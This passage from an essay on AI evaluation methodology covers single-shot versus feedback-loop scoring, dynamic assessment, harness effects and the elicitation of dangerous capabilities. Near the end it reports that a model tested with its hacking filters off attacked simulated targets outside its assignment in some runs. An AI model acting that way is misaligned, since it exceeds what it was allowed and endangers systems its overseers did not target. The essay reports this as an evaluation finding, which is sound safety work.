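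The success also must not be a coincidence. Harding and Sharadin imagine Kevin, who sorts Ming vases from forgeries, and note that his correct answers would prove little if he had memorized the labels. Feedback creates a similar problem. If Kevin can answer again after learning that he was wrong, he will always be right by his second answer, because only one option is left. That second answer is therefore no evidence that he can tell a genuine vase from a forgery.

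Harding and Sharadin suggest detecting such cases by changing the input. If a model is adding 23 and 34, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when the word "plus" replaces the plus sign. For the controller, the evaluator could change the motor or reword the request. This test would detect a model that repeats a memorized design, but not one that searches blindly, because a bisection program also finds different gains for a different motor. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that behavioral evidence may not settle why a model answers as it does, and that an evaluator may have to examine the model's internal computations.

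They also allow for abilities specific to one setting, which helps with the disagreement about turn 12. The relevant conditions include the simulator's reports for an engineer whose software always includes a simulator, but not for someone who asks a chatbot for three gains and types them into a machine. The same model may therefore be able to tune the motor in the engineer's setting but not in the other.

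Psychologists have faced this question with children. In the 1930s Lev Vygotsky described two ten-year-olds who both solved problems at the level of an average eight-year-old. With guidance, one reached a twelve-year-old's level and the other a nine-year-old's. Vygotsky argued that a test without help misses this difference. Later psychologists developed *dynamic assessment*, in which the tester teaches or gives hints as part of the test. In one version, the child is tested, taught and then tested again. In another, the tester gives increasingly explicit hints after each error and counts how many the child needs.

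The hint version closely resembles a feedback loop. Our model's score would be eleven reports, which is better than nineteen and worse than two. But dynamic assessment normally adds to the unaided score rather than replacing it, because the difference between the two is what interests the tester. That difference is also noisy. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Lita Furby warned in 1970 against relying on simple gain scores, partly for this reason. If two tests vary equally, each has a reliability of 0.8 and they correlate at 0.69, the reliability of the difference is

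$$\frac{0.8 - 0.69}{1 - 0.69} \approx 0.35.$$

Reliability is the share of the variation that reflects real differences, so about two thirds of the variation in gains would be noise.

The version with a second test suggests an easy experiment. After a success, van Dijk and Vrkic could have continued the conversation by describing a new motor and allowing one attempt. A model that had learned how gains affect the response should do better than its original 2 percent, while one that had only adjusted numbers until the errors shrank should do about as badly as before. The weights stay fixed, so the model could use what it learned only while the earlier exchange remained in its context.

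### Matching the score to the question

These accounts don't single out one correct score, so it makes more sense to start from the decision that the score should inform.

| Question | Most useful score | Details the evaluator should report |
|---|---|---|
| Will the first answer be right? | Single-shot score | Reasoning and tools allowed before the answer |
| Which model is best for a known workflow? | Success by turn, with the feedback that users will have | Kind of feedback and number of turns |
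| How much does a solved task cost? | Total cost divided by tasks solved | Cost of the oracle and of any critic |
| How much harm could someone do with the model? | Best result over many setups | Attempts, tokens, tools and safeguards |

The fourth premise is false for people who have to act on the first answer. Someone who asked these models for controller gains under the benchmark's conditions would have received a working design about one time in fifty. For these people, the single-shot test has what Harding and Sharadin call ecological validity, meaning that it is similar to the conditions of actual use.

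Single-shot scores also have practical advantages. Van Dijk and Vrkic stopped at three attempts per task because more would have cost too much across all their settings. An evaluator could instead use the turns of one 20-turn run to test a model once on up to twenty different tasks, and twenty times as many tasks make the standard error about 4.5 times smaller. Single-shot scores are also easier to compare between laboratories, because nobody has to reproduce a critic, a simulator's reports or a rule for summarizing old attempts. Laboratories still need to give the model the same reasoning budget and tools for their scores to be comparable. And without feedback, no one can leak the expected output or the grading criteria to the model during the test.

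A company that plans to let a model revise its work after failed tests should try the model that way. Yen and colleagues found that the trial can be short. On one of their programming benchmarks, giving each model a single task, with feedback and up to three attempts, led to about as good a choice of model as giving it ten tasks with five independent attempts, at one eleventh of the cost. A fourth attempt made the trial more expensive without improving the choice. One task would reveal very little if the models were more closely matched than the four in this simulation.

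Either method can cost less per solved task. Suppose one attempt at each of 100 tasks costs a dollar in total and solves 30, while a feedback loop costs ten dollars and solves 70. The single attempts cost 3.3 cents per solved task and the loop 14.3 cents. But the single attempts cost less because they solve only the easier tasks. The loop solves 40 more for an extra nine dollars, or 22.5 cents each, which is very little if a working controller saves an engineer an hour. The loop also identifies the designs that passed, whereas someone with 100 unchecked answers still has to find the 30 good ones.

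Rereading earlier turns adds many input tokens over a long loop. If the task takes 1,000 tokens to state and each design with its report adds 300, the model reads 77,000 tokens over twenty turns, compared with 20,000 over twenty independent attempts. A provider may charge less for text it has already processed, which would reduce the difference in cost.

### The same model with two harnesses

Even the results of interactive tests depend on the harness, the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like environments whose rules the model has to discover by acting in them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). The model scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context.

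Neither result is a single-shot score, since the model received responses from the environment. The foundation uses 62.7 percent to compare Astra with models from other companies, because the standard harness doesn't depend on the provider. A customer who will use OpenAI's features may learn more from the other result. The 62.7 percent result is lower than the best Astra can do in these environments.

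Harding and Sharadin treat such software as a background condition, but they consider the boundary between model and software partly a matter of convention. If the software stays the same in every evaluation, it makes sense to count it as part of the model. If it is very complex, the combination may be better described as a new model.

### Looking for the upper limit of a dangerous ability

Evaluating whether a model could help someone attack a computer network is different from choosing a programming assistant. The attacker can retry, use tools and keep only the best result. Harding and Sharadin note that the usual demand for reliability may also be wrong here, because even an occasional success could be enough to do harm.

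If a model fails a task 299 times in a row and the attempts are independent, an evaluator can be 95 percent confident that its chance of success per attempt is below 1 percent. But an attacker with 100 attempts, each with a 1 percent chance of success, would still have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. One failure, or even sixty, is therefore little evidence of what a persistent user could achieve.

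Elicitation therefore matters most in this kind of evaluation. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, has published example guidelines for it (METR, 2024). Under these guidelines, the evaluator improves the setup on practice tasks and then measures the result on separate test tasks. The final score should represent what people could plausibly get from the model with further work after its initial training. METR includes fine-tuning in that further work because an attacker might do it, whereas the argument about feedback does not include it.

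In practice the effort is always limited. When METR tested OpenAI's o1 models in 2024, a small amount of work on the surrounding software improved their performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. METR concluded that it could not confidently set an upper limit on what the models could do.

AI companies also use repeated runs. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* (January 2025) counts a hacking challenge as solved if the model succeeds in at least one of twelve attempts. It also describes its evaluations as a lower bound on the risk, because the model would probably do better with longer runs, other prompts or different software. A token limit has the same effect as a limit on attempts, because a run cut off at the limit counts as a failure even if the model was still making progress. Reporting the success rate at several token limits would show whether it had leveled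 off.

Safeguards can lower a score too. A model that refuses to write an exploit fails the task, but under Harding and Sharadin's definition the refusal isn't evidence of inability, because the model wasn't trying. Evaluators therefore test versions without safeguards. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic judged that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but not enough to cross the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

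The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release with OpenAI's filters for hacking requests turned off. The model attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). Nobody had asked for these attacks, so the percentages reflect what the models were inclined to do as well as what they could do. At these rates, one run of each model could easily have shown no such attack and no difference between the models. Ten independent runs would include at least one such attack about 97 percent of the time for Astra and 48 percent for Sol.

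### Why a feedback score is also a lower bound

Let $S(c)$ be the share of tasks that a model solves in setup $c$, where the setup includes the feedback, attempts, tokens, tools and harness. If the most a model can do means its score in the best possible setup, then for any set $T$ of setups that someone has actually tested,

$$\max_{c \in T} S(c) \;\le\; \max_{c} S(c).$$

A 20-turn score is still only a lower bound on what a model can do, though usually a higher one than a single-shot score. In the experiments of Yen and colleagues on tasks requiring specialist knowledge, Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each solved one more of their 30 tasks on the fifth and last attempt, so they might have solved another on a sixth. Better feedback or a fresh start after several failures might also help. The 36 percent on the controller tasks may be far below what the same models could achieve with a code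 interpreter.

This holds only if the successes are genuine. A lucky pass on a noisy simulator, a leaked answer or a scoring flaw can make a feedback score overstate the ability the evaluator wants to measure. The people in question must also be able to use the same setup. A score that depends on a critic with the answer key is weak evidence of what an attacker without such a critic could do.

Tests can run out of difficult tasks too. METR measures the length of task a model can complete half of the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In May 2026 it reported at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that measurements above that length were unreliable with its current tasks. "At least" is also the right wording for a feedback score, once the evaluator has checked that the successes are real.
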